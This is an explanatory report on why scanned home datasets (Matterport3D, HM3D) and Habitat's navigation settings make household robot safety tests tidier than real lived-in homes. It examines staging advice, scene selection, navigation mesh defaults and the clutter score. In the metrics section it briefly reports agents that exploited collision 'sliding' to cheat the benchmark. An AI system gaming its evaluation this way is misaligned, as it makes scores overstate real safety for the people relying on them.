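# Tidy scanned homes and cluttered occupied homes in household robot safety testing

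## How a real home becomes a simulated test home

Researchers train and test many household robots in simulated homes before putting them in real ones. Designers invent some of these simulated homes. Others are 3D models of real buildings, which software reconstructs from colour and depth images. A collection of these models is called a scanned home dataset. Two prominent datasets, Matterport3D and Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D), rely on cameras from Matterport, whose equipment estate agents use to make virtual tours of properties for sale. A robot's record in these models is evidence about its safety in lived-in homes only to the extent that the models resemble them.

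Before a property scan, a homeowner might clear the living room floor, put the shoes in a cupboard and drop the charging cable into a drawer. On an ordinary evening, the cable runs from the wall to the sofa, a shoe lies near the door and a toy car stands on the rug. A robot that trains in the scan practises with the walls, sofa and table, which are the same on both days, but not with the cable, shoe or toy. In this report, a staged home is one that somebody cleaned, cleared or arranged before the camera arrived, like the scanned room. An occupied home has its residents' belongings where they normally lie, like the room in the evening. Clutter means loose objects on floors, surfaces or routes, excluding fixed furniture.

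The case for simulation is mostly practical. In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) presented a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through scanned homes. They argued that training in the physical world is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce in another laboratory, that a badly trained robot can injure people or damage itself, and that rare situations are hard to stage. Their learning robots each took 75 million steps. At one step a second, a physical robot would need about 2.4 years of continuous driving, whereas Habitat can render over 10,000 images a second on one graphics processor. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) also recommended simulation, chiefly because it makes experiments repeatable, though they recalled an old complaint in robotics that "simulations are doomed to succeed".

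The approach remains in use. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) describes a benchmark in which robots explore HM3D home scans and answer questions in the Habitat simulator. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025) lists HM3D as the largest collection of scans, alongside computer-generated alternatives such as ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses.

### Preparing and capturing the rooms

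A home can lose its everyday clutter before it is scanned, because scanning companies and estate agents advise people to tidy first. In *5 Tips to Make your 3D Showcases Picture Perfect*, Matterport advised its customers that great scans start with "beautifully staged spaces" and told them to remove stray coffee cups. Its instructions for the Pro2 Lite camera included "Tidy up and remove personal items." Home sellers get similar advice. The scanning firm Virtuance (2019) asks them to declutter and put all personal items away, and Helen Oliveri's *How to Prepare Your Home for Professional Photography*, an estate agent's checklist, includes hiding shoes and removing visible cords. Sellers have to clear away more for a 3D tour than for ordinary photographs, because they can't pile possessions out of view behind a rotating camera. Inman's *6 tips to help your clients prepare for a 3-D tour* (2015)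 therefore recommends that sellers "completely declutter" instead of just moving things.

Matterport also warned that objects that move between scans cause errors in the finished model, so an operator has a technical reason, as well as a cosmetic one, to put away anything a resident might pick up partway through. These instructions, however, do not establish what the occupants of any particular home in a dataset did.

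*Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes how homes are scanned. A tripod holds three colour cameras and three depth cameras, which point slightly up, level and slightly down. The rig turns through six positions and produces 18 images with a depth value for most pixels. The operator then moves the tripod about 2.5 m and repeats the process until the scans cover the whole walkable floor. Matterport advises a lens height of 66 to 68 inches, roughly 1.7 m, which suits a person walking through a virtual tour.

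That height is less suitable for recording objects on the floor. Suppose the back edge of a footstool 40 cm high is 2 m from a lens at 1.7 m. The stool then hides about 60 cm of floor behind it, enough for a pair of shoes, unless another tripod position fills the gap. According to Matterport's manual for an early camera, the MC200, objects within 18 inches (46 cm) of the camera do not appear in the model, and the camera does not cover the area directly beneath it. Matterport recommended lowering the tripod for objects at ground level, but this takes extra time. It also advised users to change the room by pushing rubbish bins against the walls, moving ornaments to the back of the shelf, and removing or covering small shiny appliances, which can leave holes in the model. People and pets must stay out of view. Later cameras may have different limits, but any camera on a tripod misses an object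 that furniture hides from every position.

### From images to a floor the robot can use

Matterport's software next estimates where the camera stood for each image, aligns the images and fits a single textured mesh to the visible surfaces. The mesh is made of small triangles with colour mapped onto them. Chang and colleagues judged by eye that matching surface points usually lie within 1 cm of each other after alignment, with rare errors of 10 cm or more. A phone cable is only a few millimetres thick, so it may appear as a dark line on a flat floor, visible to the robot's colour camera but with no height for a wheel to catch on. The mesh also joins objects that touch, so a cup on a scanned table is part of the table unless somebody separates them afterwards.

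Dataset builders then choose which scans to include. Privacy limits the choice early because, as Chang and colleagues noted, data from private homes needs permission and is difficult to capture and distribute. Builders also select for quality. For their experiments, Savva and colleagues inspected 572 scans from an older collection, Gibson, rated each from 0 to 5 for holes and poor textures, and kept the 106 that scored at least 4. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, likewise chose their 1,000 scenes from a larger pool by inspection. Savva and colleagues rated the Gibson meshes, not the tidiness of the homes, but crowded rooms have more hidden surfaces and so a greater chance of holes. Filtering for clean geometry could therefore remove cluttered homes unintentionally. Savva and colleagues did not test for that effect.

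A mesh that looks like a home still has to become a place where a robot can drive. For this the simulator computes a navigation mesh, a map of the floor on which a robot of given radius, height and step limit may move. AI Habitat's *esp::nav::NavMeshSettings struct*, a page of the simulator's documentation, lists these quantities along with the size of the cells into which the software divides the scene. Several of the settings bear on clutter:

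- The step limit determines which bumps count as floor. If a shoe in the scan is lower than the limit, the robot may pass over it as it would over a door sill.
- The radius determines which gaps are passable. The virtual robot of Savva and colleagues was a cylinder 20 cm wide, which fits between a bag and a sofa where a wider machine would have to push.
- The minimum region size removes small isolated patches of floor, so a square of carpet ringed by boxes can vanish from the map.

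Putting the missing objects back also takes deliberate effort. According to AI Habitat's *NavMeshSettings class*, recomputing the navigation mesh leaves out static objects that a researcher has added to the scene by default. A researcher could place a toy on the rug, see it in the camera images and still have a navigation mesh that shows the rug as clear.

Scanned homes don't have to be tidy, however. *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat* (2020) describes a tool that lets researchers scan a building of their own, import it into Habitat and generate test runs there. They could scan a home as it is on an ordinary evening, with the tripod set low.

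### Tasks

A test consists of many episodes, each with a start, a goal and a limit on time or steps. Three kinds of task recur in the experiments on clutter.

The simplest task is reaching a coordinate, called PointGoal navigation. The robot must reach a target such as "5 m ahead and 2 m to the left" without a map. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this is trivial in an empty space but was beyond existing systems in realistic, cluttered environments that those systems had not explored before. In Habitat's version, the robot could turn by 10 degrees, move forward by 25 cm or stop, with at most 500 actions. The software chose a random starting point on the navigable floor and a goal on the same storey that could be reached from there. Every episode was therefore solvable, and clutter such as laundry in a hallway never made a goal unreachable.

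To keep the episodes from being too easy, Savva and colleagues compared the shortest walkable route with the straight-line distance and discarded most episodes in which the two were nearly equal. This cut the share of near-straight routes in Gibson from 37% to 10%. They found that all scores appeared inflated without this step. The filter favours routes around walls and large furniture. Steering round a shoe adds a few centimetres to a route that averages about 7 m in Gibson, so floor clutter barely changes the ratio of the two distances.

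The second task, called vision-and-language navigation, is following a verbal route such as "leave the bedroom, pass the sofa and stop at the kitchen door". The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) describes platforms for this task, including a simulator built on Matterport3D. Savva and colleagues pointed out that in some early work the robot jumped 1 to 2 m at a time between fixed points. It touched nothing in between, so it could not collide with a toy on the floor there.

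Pick-and-place, in which the robot grasps a named item and sets it down in a named place, is the task that most resembles housework. The robot can't lift items in a raw scan because they are part of the same continuous surface as the table. Experimenters therefore have to add separate object models to the scan or use a synthetic room, and in both cases they choose how much surface clutter to put around the target.

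Möller, Furnari and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* that several standard navigation tasks leave people out or treat them as static obstacles. They defended such tasks as a convenient way to study general navigation ability. In these tasks, nobody can step into the robot's path or drop a bag there.

### Scores, and the vase they can miss

The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes its task, regardless of what it touches on the way. Anderson and colleagues recommended counting an episode as a success only if the robot declares that it has finished and is then within a set distance of the goal, by default twice its own width. Requiring the declaration keeps a robot from succeeding just by reaching the goal by chance.

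The same working group proposed a measure of path efficiency, Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. Suppose the shortest path is 6 m in each of four episodes. The robot travels 6 m, 8 m and 12 m in three successful episodes and fails in the fourth. The episodes contribute 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 2.25/4, or about 0.56, while the success rate is 75%.

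SPL can penalise a robot for avoiding an obstacle. If the navigation mesh omits a toy on the rug, the shortest path runs straight through the toy. A robot that goes round it and travels 6.3 m scores 0.95 for the episode, while one that drives through it scores 1.

The collision rate is the share of episodes with a contact that the benchmark counts as unsafe. Definitions and counting methods differ. Savva and colleagues instead reported the average number of collisions per successful episode. If 100 successful episodes include 20 contacts, that average is 0.2 whether the contacts are spread over 20 episodes or all occur in one, but the collision rate is 20% in the first case and 1% in the second. Anderson and colleagues listed contact with obstacles as an optional addition to reporting SPL.

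Savva and colleagues found that a robot can often reach its goal while still colliding frequently. One of their robots had no camera or depth sensor. It knew only its position and the direction of the goal, and it found its way largely by bumping into walls and following them. It still reached the goal in 62% of the Gibson test episodes, compared with 89% for a robot with a depth sensor. In successful episodes, it had the most collisions of any type tested.

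Collisions did little to hinder the robot in that simulator, partly because of a rule known as sliding. When the virtual robot hit an obstacle at an angle, it slid along the surface and kept going. Game engines use the same rule to make a player's movement smooth, according to *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), while a real robot would bump and stop. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), by the organisers of the 2020 Habitat challenge, illustrated how sliding produced "cheating" agents. By 2025 researchers commonly switched it off, and *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports only one exception among the code repositories it examined, although Habitat still enabled sliding by default. Without sliding, a collision impedes the robot's progress but does not by itself turn a success into a failure.

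Suppose a robot knocks over and breaks a vase beside its route, then continues to its target along the shortest path. Its success score and SPL for the episode are both 1. The robot has shown task competence, the ability to get the job done, but has failed at safe conduct, which means doing the job without harm to people, property or itself. Only a collision measure that covers vases could record the difference. If the vase had been part of a scan in the 2019 version of Habitat, it could not have fallen, because it would have been a rigid piece of the room. The developers still listed physical interaction with objects as future work.

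### Four meanings of "tidy"

A test home may be called tidy for at least four reasons. It may contain few loose objects. Its floors may be clear, regardless of what is on the tables. Its belongings may be neatly arranged, for example with books on shelves and cups in a row. Or it may look expensive or spacious.

Homes in property advertisements often have few loose objects, good order and a clear floor, but these properties are separate. A playroom with 200 toys on its shelves has many loose objects, yet it is orderly and its floor is clear. A nearly empty flat can have a cable across the doorway, which is a hazard for anything on wheels. The state of the floor matters most for a robot that only drives. It may be irrelevant for a robot arm, for which the number of objects around the target and the way they lean on or cover one another matter more.

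Room size also affects how easily a robot can avoid collisions, since ten objects that leave wide passages in a large room may block a small one. The buildings in Matterport3D, which its users have described as very tidy, are large, and some are hotels and offices. Chang and colleagues gave an average floor space of 517 m², and Anderson and colleagues counted 24.5 rooms per building. If a robot rarely hits anything there, the reason may be bare floors, wide rooms or both, and the collision rate alone cannot show which.

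## Matterport3D: the tidiness its users reported

Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Technical University of Munich published Matterport3D in 2017. It is still used, for example for the scenes in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026). The dataset covers 90 buildings, mostly homes, with some offices, hotels and churches. Its 194,400 images with colour and depth form 10,800 panoramas of 18 images each. Each panorama shows the view in nearly all directions from a single tripod position. In *Publishing 3D Data for AI Image Recognition* (2017), New mistook the panoramas for 10,800 separate 3D models, which would make the collection far more varied than it is.

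Nothing in the rooms was supposed to move during scanning. Chang and colleagues listed this among the dataset's strengths, because a stationary camera in a static scene produces images without motion blur. A static scene also means that each building appears in only one arrangement, so a hall floor that was bare on the day of the scan is bare in every test.

### Where the scans came from

Chang and colleagues credited Matterport with capturing and donating the data, and thanked the Matterport photographers who agreed to contribute. In its announcement of the dataset, Matterport said the spaces were "offered up by customers" and had all been captured with its Pro 3D Camera. Both accounts can be true if the photographers were customers who used the company's cameras.

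Matterport held roughly 7,500 times as much 3D data as it was releasing, according to the announcement, which gave no criteria for choosing these 90 buildings. Under the current academic licence, Matterport alone decides which models researchers receive. Under separate Matterport terms, customers can volunteer their own spaces through a web form, but those terms are undated and don't show whether the owners of these 90 buildings used the form.

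None of these documents explains why the homes were scanned. New described Matterport as a company that builds models for real estate, construction and other industries. A reasonable guess is that many of the homes were for sale, but an owner could also have ordered a scan to plan a renovation or advertise a holiday let.

Outside researchers would find it hard to settle the question. Matterport's licence prohibits users of the data from trying to identify a building's address or owner, and AI Habitat lists the Matterport3D scenes under that licence. The rule protects the households' privacy, but it also prevents a researcher from finding a family and asking whether their hallway usually looked the way it does in the scan.

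### The bias statement

The description of these homes as tidy comes from Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They used Matterport3D to build Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which a virtual robot follows written directions through a building. In a short passage on limitations, they reported three biases:

- Most of the living spaces were "scrupulously clean and tidy, and often luxurious".
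- The dataset contained very few people and animals.
- The camera positions generally offered "commanding views", and were not necessarily places where a robot would find itself.

These observations are not measurements. In the passage, Anderson and colleagues don't define tidiness, rate rooms or count objects on the floor, and "most" could mean 55% of the living spaces or 95%. Their observations still deserve some weight because they had checked the routes through every building by hand and so knew the collection well.

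The passage also does not mention whether the floors were clear, so although it is good evidence that the homes looked neat, it is weaker evidence that a wheeled robot could have moved through them unobstructed.

Chang and colleagues had annotators mark and name 50,811 items in 2,056 Matterport3D rooms, or about 25 per room. This total is a poor measure of clutter because it includes parts of the building, such as walls and doors. The team tested automatic labelling on 20 classes, including sofas, sinks and bathtubs but not toys, bags or cables. Anyone counting shoes would have to start from the annotators' 1,659 original labels, and would still miss shoes that the scan failed to capture.

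A few details suggest that some homes kept their personal touches. Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021), in *Airbert*, show a test building with Christmas decorations, which none of the training houses had. Anderson and colleagues illustrated their benchmark with four randomly selected routes, one of which starts in front of a family picture, an item that sellers often have to take down. Another route runs past a swimming pool to a bar with wine bottles, which fits the remark about luxury better. The decorations and the picture are evidence against uniform staging, but they don't show that any floor was untidy.

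The other two biases come from the scanning method. Operators have to keep people and pets out of view. They also choose where to place the camera, which stands at head height, whereas a low robot behind a sofa has most of its view blocked.

Anderson and colleagues suggested that researchers could reduce the biases by scanning more buildings, and cited Stanford 2D-3D-S as a recent academic dataset made with a Matterport camera. This shows that a university team can make its own scans, but according to Chang and colleagues, the data come from three office buildings, so they include no untidy homes.

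### What people put away before a scan

Matterport's advice to begin with staged rooms comes from its tips for the Pro 3D Camera, which captured all 90 buildings. The tips are undated, so some of the photographers may have finished before the company published them, but they are the closest available evidence of what Matterport wanted its customers to do.

An operator could also leave out an entire room. A Matterport camera guide on Manuals.online instructs users to close the doors to areas they will not scan. A household could move its clutter into a spare bedroom and shut the door, and a robot in the resulting model would encounter a closed door instead of the clutter. Chang and colleagues describe scans that cover the whole walkable floor, so there is no sign that rooms were commonly left out of Matterport3D.

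Photographers' checklists describe ordinary practice in more detail. Three examples are *Home Prep Guide*, which a property-photography business gives to agents and homeowners; HomeTrack's *Preparing for Your First Photoshoot*; and a list that a member posted on the We Get Around Network, a forum for photographers who use Matterport cameras. Some lists for ordinary property photographs also include instructions for families to remove toys and high chairs.

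| Objects | Advice | What the scan then lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cords and wires | *Home Prep Guide* and HomeTrack: hide them | Floor clutter that can catch a wheel |
| Pet bowls | *Home Prep Guide* and HomeTrack: put them away | Low floor clutter, some of it full of water |
| Pet crates, pet toys and litter boxes | *Home Prep Guide* for crates, HomeTrack for toys and litter boxes: put them away | Floor clutter that narrows a route |
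| Bins | *Home Prep Guide*: hide them; We Get Around Network: remove them | Floor clutter that a robot can tip over |
| Bathroom mats | We Get Around Network: remove them | Loose edges that a robot can drag or climb |
| Remote controls and paperwork | *Home Prep Guide* for remotes, HomeTrack for paperwork: hide or clear them | Surface clutter around an object that a robot arm must pick up |

Virtuance also warns customers that nobody can edit a 3D scan and that its photographers will not touch personal items, so the owner has to remove anything unwanted before the scan.

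The purpose of a scan affects what people leave in view. In *Program Matterport*, Airbnb offers selected hosts a free scan to confirm that their homes are accessible to disabled guests. It asks them to remove clutter and hide bins, but also to set out portable ramps, place shower chairs in the shower and keep hoists visible. A scan from this programme could therefore combine a clearer floor than usual with equipment that a care robot needs to avoid.

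Neither Matterport's own instructions nor these checklists prove what anyone put away in a particular Matterport3D home. Some of the checklists may be newer than the dataset, none mentions it, and sellers don't always follow instructions. The tidiness could also have other causes. People who pay for a scan may have large houses with plenty of storage, customers may volunteer the homes they are proudest of, and Matterport may have picked attractive models.

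Anyone who wants more realistic scans needs to know why the homes were tidy, though the reason makes no difference to a robot in the simulator. If the owners had tidied up, a researcher could scan similar homes without telling the occupants to prepare. If the selection of homes favored tidy ones, the researcher would need to recruit different households.

### How Room-to-Room skips the floor

In Room-to-Room, the robot jumps between fixed points, so objects left lying around during the scan have little effect on it. The points are where the tripod stood, and each building has an average of 117 of them, about 2.25 m apart.

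Anderson and colleagues decided which jumps to allow in three steps:

1. They traced straight lines between camera positions through the 3D model to detect obstacles.
2. They deleted connections longer than 5 m.
3. They checked each building's map by hand and corrected it for obstacles that the model lacked, such as windows and mirrors.

In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) cite correspondence with one of the benchmark's authors about the manual check. People added or removed connections based on whether they thought a robot could get through, "including by avoiding minor obstacles".

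If a pair of shoes lies between two camera positions in a hallway, a human checker can decide that there is enough space to go round them, and the robot then jumps past them every time. Tidying removes objects before the scan, and the map of permitted jumps keeps the robot from hitting any that remain, so a collision rate from this benchmark would be meaningless.

When Krantz and colleagues transferred the positions into the 3D models, they found that some were on top of furniture, usually tables, where a robot on the floor could not reach them.

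Anderson and colleagues chose this design because they wanted the robot to see real photographs, which exist only for the places where the camera stood. The 3D models had gaps, especially at windows and mirrors, so they were a poorer substitute. Anderson and colleagues also argued that jumps are not a serious limitation for most high-level tasks, since a physical robot need not reconsider its whole plan after every small movement. That is a fair defence of a test of whether a robot understands directions. Krantz and colleagues replied that the systems which handle short movements and work out a robot's location are "far from perfect", and that a robot planning a route has to learn their limits. Their argument matters more for safety, because a robot breaks a lamp or runs over a cable during those short movements.

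Krantz and colleagues therefore rebuilt the task in Habitat as VLN-CE. The robot moves forward 25 cm at a time or turns by 15 degrees, so an average route takes about 56 actions instead of four to six jumps. It also has to avoid getting stuck on obstacles. Their best robot reached the goal in about a third of episodes in buildings it had not seen. Scores were much lower than in the original setting, which the team took as a sign that earlier results may have been inflated.

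The difference does not measure the effect of clutter, because in VLN-CE the robot also lost its exact location, its ready-made map and the well-framed views that camera operators had chosen. Only 77% of the original routes worked in the 3D models, but the share that failed does not measure the effect of clutter either. About 5% of all routes included a camera position with no usable floor nearby, and most of the other failures came from breaks in the model. Some breaks were holes in the reconstruction, and others were places where somebody had moved a chair or closed a door between captures, despite Matterport's advice to keep everything still.

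Krantz and colleagues kept only the routes that worked in VLN-CE, so the benchmark excludes paths blocked by a scanned chair. The robot can collide with scanned furniture, but the simulation lacks anything the owner put away before the scan, such as a bag stored in a cupboard. Other researchers have since added obstructions to Room-to-Room routes to make up for this.

### Rental photographs and house tours

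Robots in Room-to-Room train in only 61 of the 90 buildings, a small sample of what homes look like, so researchers have added images from the internet. These are mainly used to teach a robot how words relate to rooms and objects before it practises navigation.

BnB, the largest of the sets described here, contains 1.4 million indoor images that Guhur and colleagues collected from about 140,000 Airbnb listings. They noted that hosts often upload "attractive and unique photos" and may focus on the amenities they want to highlight. They limited the collection to the United States, partly to get good English captions and partly because homes there resemble the ones in Matterport3D. Pretraining on BnB improved results on Room-to-Room, and the gains were significant when the robot had navigation instructions from only a few houses.

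The greater variety of the 140,000 listings probably does not extend to everyday clutter, such as charging cables on the floor. Hosts have a commercial reason to photograph a rental when it is ready for guests, with the beds made and the previous visitors' bags gone. This is an inference from hosts' incentives and is not based on a count of objects in the photographs.

BnB also leaves out the space between camera positions. To imitate a walk through a house, Guhur and colleagues joined several photographs from one listing, typically four to seven, and combined their captions into an instruction. The robot sees a bedroom and then a kitchen, with no hallway between them. *HOP* (2022) used the same collection, discarded the nearly half of the images that had no captions, and formed 342,000 sequences of five to seven images. Any preparation common to the original photographs therefore carries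 over into later training data.

The tidiness of homes in house-tour videos is less certain. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision-and-Language Navigation from YouTube Videos*, turned such videos into routes with matching instructions, in a dataset called YouTube-VLN. An estate agent's tour probably shows a home that somebody has prepared, while a resident filming an ordinary day might leave toys on the carpet. The dataset's tidiness depends on the mix of these videos, which can't be inferred from the label "house tour". A continuous video can at least show the floor between rooms, which a set of rental photographs usually omits.

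## HM3D: how scenes were selected and what its clutter score measures

Researchers who find Matterport3D too tidy might look to HM3D for more ordinary homes, because it has about eleven times as many buildings and its builders published a clutter score for it. Facebook AI's *Introducing the Habitat-Matterport 3D research data set for training embodied AI* (2021) described 1,000 scans of apartments, family houses, offices and shops. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that the buildings are in 38 countries, with one to eight storeys and floor areas from 49 to 2,172 m². Their examples include restaurants, gyms and a nightclub, and they don't say what share of the 1,000 are homes.

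### How owners contributed their scans

Matterport contacted its users and asked them to donate scans, according to the supplement to Ramakrishnan and colleagues' paper. In its message, Matterport suggested that such data could one day help a robot search a smoke-filled house or an assistant find lost car keys, and told recipients that it had identified their 3D model as "an ideal space" for the project. Donors were not paid, and they confirmed that they had the necessary rights and permissions.

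This wording implies that the models already existed, so the owners probably prepared their homes, or left them alone, for the scans' original purposes rather than tidying up for the robots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't report those purposes. As with Matterport3D, they could have ranged from advertising a property to planning a renovation. The message also suggests that Matterport made its own selection before the dataset's builders saw any scans, but the supplement gives no criteria for it.

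Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that their donors were not typical. Donors needed a camera that cost about $3,000, an internet connection and an address in a region where Matterport sold the camera. Their warning, which concerned wealth and geography, was that software developed on the dataset might work only in a subset of real buildings. Scans from 38 countries add more kinds of building, but an owner in any of those countries may clear the floor before scanning.

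Matterport's reviewers then searched the images for personal information, including letters, notes and diplomas, and blurred whatever they found. This changed how some surface clutter looked but not how much there was, because a blurred letter is still on the table.

### Two rounds of selection

Fifteen volunteers inspected a larger pool of candidate scenes and rated each from 1 to 5. They checked for holes and cracks, realistic and dense furnishing, closed doors, and "interactive potential", meaning objects that a person might use. They also had measurements of how well the floors connected. Three experts then sorted the highly rated scenes and selected from them to keep a range of building heights. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated that curation, annotation and release took more than 800 hours.

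Some of these criteria favoured fuller homes. An empty property would have scored lower for furnishing, whereas almost all the properties in another dataset, from the property company Zillow, are unfurnished. A kitchen with pans and a kettle has more interactive potential than one with bare worktops. The builders also rejected scenes with many closed doors, which would have excluded some homes where people had moved their clutter into spare rooms before the scan.

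However, nobody rated everyday mess. A show flat with sofas, lamps and a bowl of fruit could earn top marks for furnishing, and so could a family living room with toys all over the rug. Several of the rejection rules listed by Ramakrishnan and colleagues may even have removed untidy homes by accident:

- They rejected scenes in which objects moved partway through scanning, which is more likely if people are living around the camera.
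- They rejected scenes with large holes in the surfaces of objects, which are more likely in crowded rooms.
- They rejected "uninteresting content", with basement storage areas among the examples.
- They rejected scenes with visible people.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that their selection rules might have changed the mix of buildings, but mentioned difficult surface materials and lighting rather than mess. They did not compare the rejected scenes with the accepted ones, so the effect on untidy homes can only be inferred.

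According to AI Habitat's download page, *Habitat Matterport Dataset*, each scene comes with a rating, its numbers of floors and rooms, several measurements and a label for whether large parts of it are furnished. None of these fields records staging or loose objects on the floor. AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* reports that annotators later marked an average of 661 objects per scene in 216 of the spaces, but an object count doesn't show how tidy a home was.

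No one appears to have published an audit of staging or floor clutter in HM3D. Anyone can view 900 of the scenes on the dataset's website (only the 100 test scenes are withheld), so an auditor could count the loose objects on the floor in a random sample of homes. *LIVIN* (2026) presents digital replicas of lived-in homes that keep the residents' everyday belongings and the observed layout. It shows that some researchers want such homes for testing, but it does not measure how tidy HM3D is.

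The realism of HM3D's images also doesn't show whether its scenes are as cluttered as occupied homes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared views rendered from several datasets with real photographs, using FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. HM3D scored 20.5 against photographs of the Matterport3D buildings, better than the 24.4 for Matterport3D's own 3D models. But the photographs came from Matterport3D and Gibson. If those buildings were tidy when photographed, a low FID means that HM3D resembles photographs of tidy buildings.

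### The scene clutter score

Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated a scene clutter score for HM3D and five other datasets:

scene clutter score = mesh area within 0.5 m of navigable regions / navigable area

Both quantities are in square metres, so the score has no unit. The 0.5 m limit is meant to include surfaces near the robot's possible routes, "e.g., furniture, and interior walls", and exclude surfaces outside the building. Clutter therefore includes walls by design, which makes the term much broader than loose objects on the floor.

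| Dataset | Scenes | Average navigable area per scene | Scene clutter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTHOR | 75 | 10 m² | 8.2 |
| HM3D | 1,000 | 113 m² | 3.90 |
| Replica | 18 | 31 m² | 3.4 |
| ScanNet | 1,613 | 7 m² | 3.15 |
| Gibson | 571 | 143 m² | 3.14 |
| Matterport3D | 90 | 336 m² | 2.99 |

The average areas are the published totals divided by the number of scenes. HM3D's clutter score is 30% higher than Matterport3D's and 24% higher than Gibson's. Ramakrishnan and colleagues described HM3D's scenes as 1.2 times more cluttered than those of previous datasets. AI Habitat calls their clutter "comparable" to that of other large datasets. The 2025 survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* repeats the figures and describes Gibson and Matterport3D as less cluttered. A reader could easily take this to mean that HM3D's homes are messier.

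### A cable in a bare room

An empty room, 4 m by 3 m with a 2.5 m ceiling and the door shut, can illustrate what changes the score. The robot in these calculations has a radius of 0.1 m, so its centre can't come closer than 0.1 m to a wall. The navigable area is therefore 3.8 m × 2.8 m, or 10.64 m².

The mesh area depends on how the 0.5 m is measured, which the published definition leaves open:

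- If only horizontal distance counts, the whole room qualifies. The floor and ceiling contribute 12 m² each and the walls 35 m². The score is 59/10.64, or about 5.5.
- If distance counts in all three dimensions, the ceiling is too far away and only the lowest 49 cm of the walls qualifies. The floor contributes 12 m² and the walls about 6.9 m². The score is 18.9/10.64, or about 1.8.

Checking the analysis code that Ramakrishnan and colleagues released should settle this. Their published totals suggest the three-dimensional reading. HM3D has 112,500 m² of navigable area in about 10,600 rooms, or 10.6 m² per room, almost exactly the same as the room in the example. Under the horizontal reading, a bare room of that size would score 5.5, yet HM3D averages only 3.90 even with furniture. This evidence is not conclusive, because open-plan rooms have fewer walls and scans have gaps.

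A cable 3 m long and 6 mm thick, added to the room, has a surface area of π × 0.006 × 3, or about 0.06 m². Dividing this by 10.64 gives an increase in the room's score of about 0.005, under either reading of the definition. It would take about 170 such cables to raise the score by 0.91, the gap between Matterport3D and HM3D. The increase is the same whether the cable runs along the skirting board or across the doorway at ankle height, although only the second position is likely to trip a person or snag a robot.

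Bulky floor clutter has a larger effect. On the three-dimensional reading, a cardboard box 40 cm on each side adds about 0.64 m² of surface and removes about 0.35 m² of navigable floor, which raises the score from 1.8 to 1.9. Ten boxes, spaced well apart, would raise it to about 3.5. A home full of boxes could therefore have a high score, but so could a home with many cupboards. Room size also affects the score. An empty room of 3 m by 2 m scores about 2.2, more than the larger room with one box in it.

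This makes the published ranking hard to interpret. RoboTHOR, a synthetic dataset based on real layouts, has the highest score and only 10 m² of navigable area per scene, so part of its lead may come from having a lot of wall relative to floor. Digital furniture may also include backs and undersides that a camera in a real room would never capture. Scene size can't fully explain the ranking, since ScanNet's scenes are even smaller and score 3.15. But almost all of ScanNet's scans have severe faults, and missing surfaces reduce the mesh area.

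Matterport3D may rank last for clutter because its living spaces were very tidy, as Anderson and colleagues observed. The ranking could just as well be due to the size of its buildings, which have three times as much navigable area on average as those in HM3D.

Gibson's clutter scores provide limited evidence on whether choosing clean scans also removes cluttered homes. The score is 3.14 for all 571 buildings and 3.04 for the 106 that passed the quality inspection by Savva and colleagues. A drop is expected if the inspection removed cluttered homes, but this one is only 3%. Faulty scans can also contain false surfaces that add to the mesh area, so excluding them could lower the score even if the remaining homes were no tidier.

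HM3D's clutter score describes reasonably well how much wall and furniture surrounds a robot's routes, but it is a poor guide to everyday mess. It is an even worse guide to hazard, which depends on what an object is and where it lies.

### When a shoe counts as floor

The navigation mesh supplies the denominator of the clutter score and also determines what the simulated robot can bump into. AI Habitat's *esp::nav::PathFinder class* describes how the simulator builds the mesh. The simulator treats the robot as a rigid upright cylinder, divides the scene into small boxes called voxels, and finds the top surfaces where the cylinder could stand without intersecting anything or hanging over an edge. It then applies limits on slope and step height.

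For HM3D's statistics, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a cylinder 0.1 m in radius and 1.5 m high, but they did not give the step limit. AI Habitat's documentation describes that setting without giving a default value. A user on the Chinese programming site CSDN posted a copy of the official tutorial for Savva and colleagues' simulator, and that copy lists the defaults. The default radius and height match the ones used for HM3D, so the other defaults probably applied too, although they may differ in other versions of the software.

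| Setting | Default | Effect on clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Robot radius | 0.1 m | A gap slightly wider than 20 cm can count as a route |
| Robot height | 1.5 m | The floor under tables and beds is not navigable |
| Step limit | 0.2 m | Low objects can count as floor |
| Voxel width | 0.05 m | Narrow obstacles are widened to whole cells |
| Voxel height | 0.2 m | Heights are sorted into 20 cm layers |
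| Minimum region size | 20 voxels | Isolated patches below about 1 m² disappear |

A typical shoe is about 10 cm high, a toy car perhaps 5 cm and a pet bowl 7 cm. All are below the 20 cm limit, so even if the scan captured them, the simulator can treat them as floor. The software sorts heights into 20 cm layers, so an object slightly taller than the limit may also be treated as floor, depending on where the boundary between layers falls.

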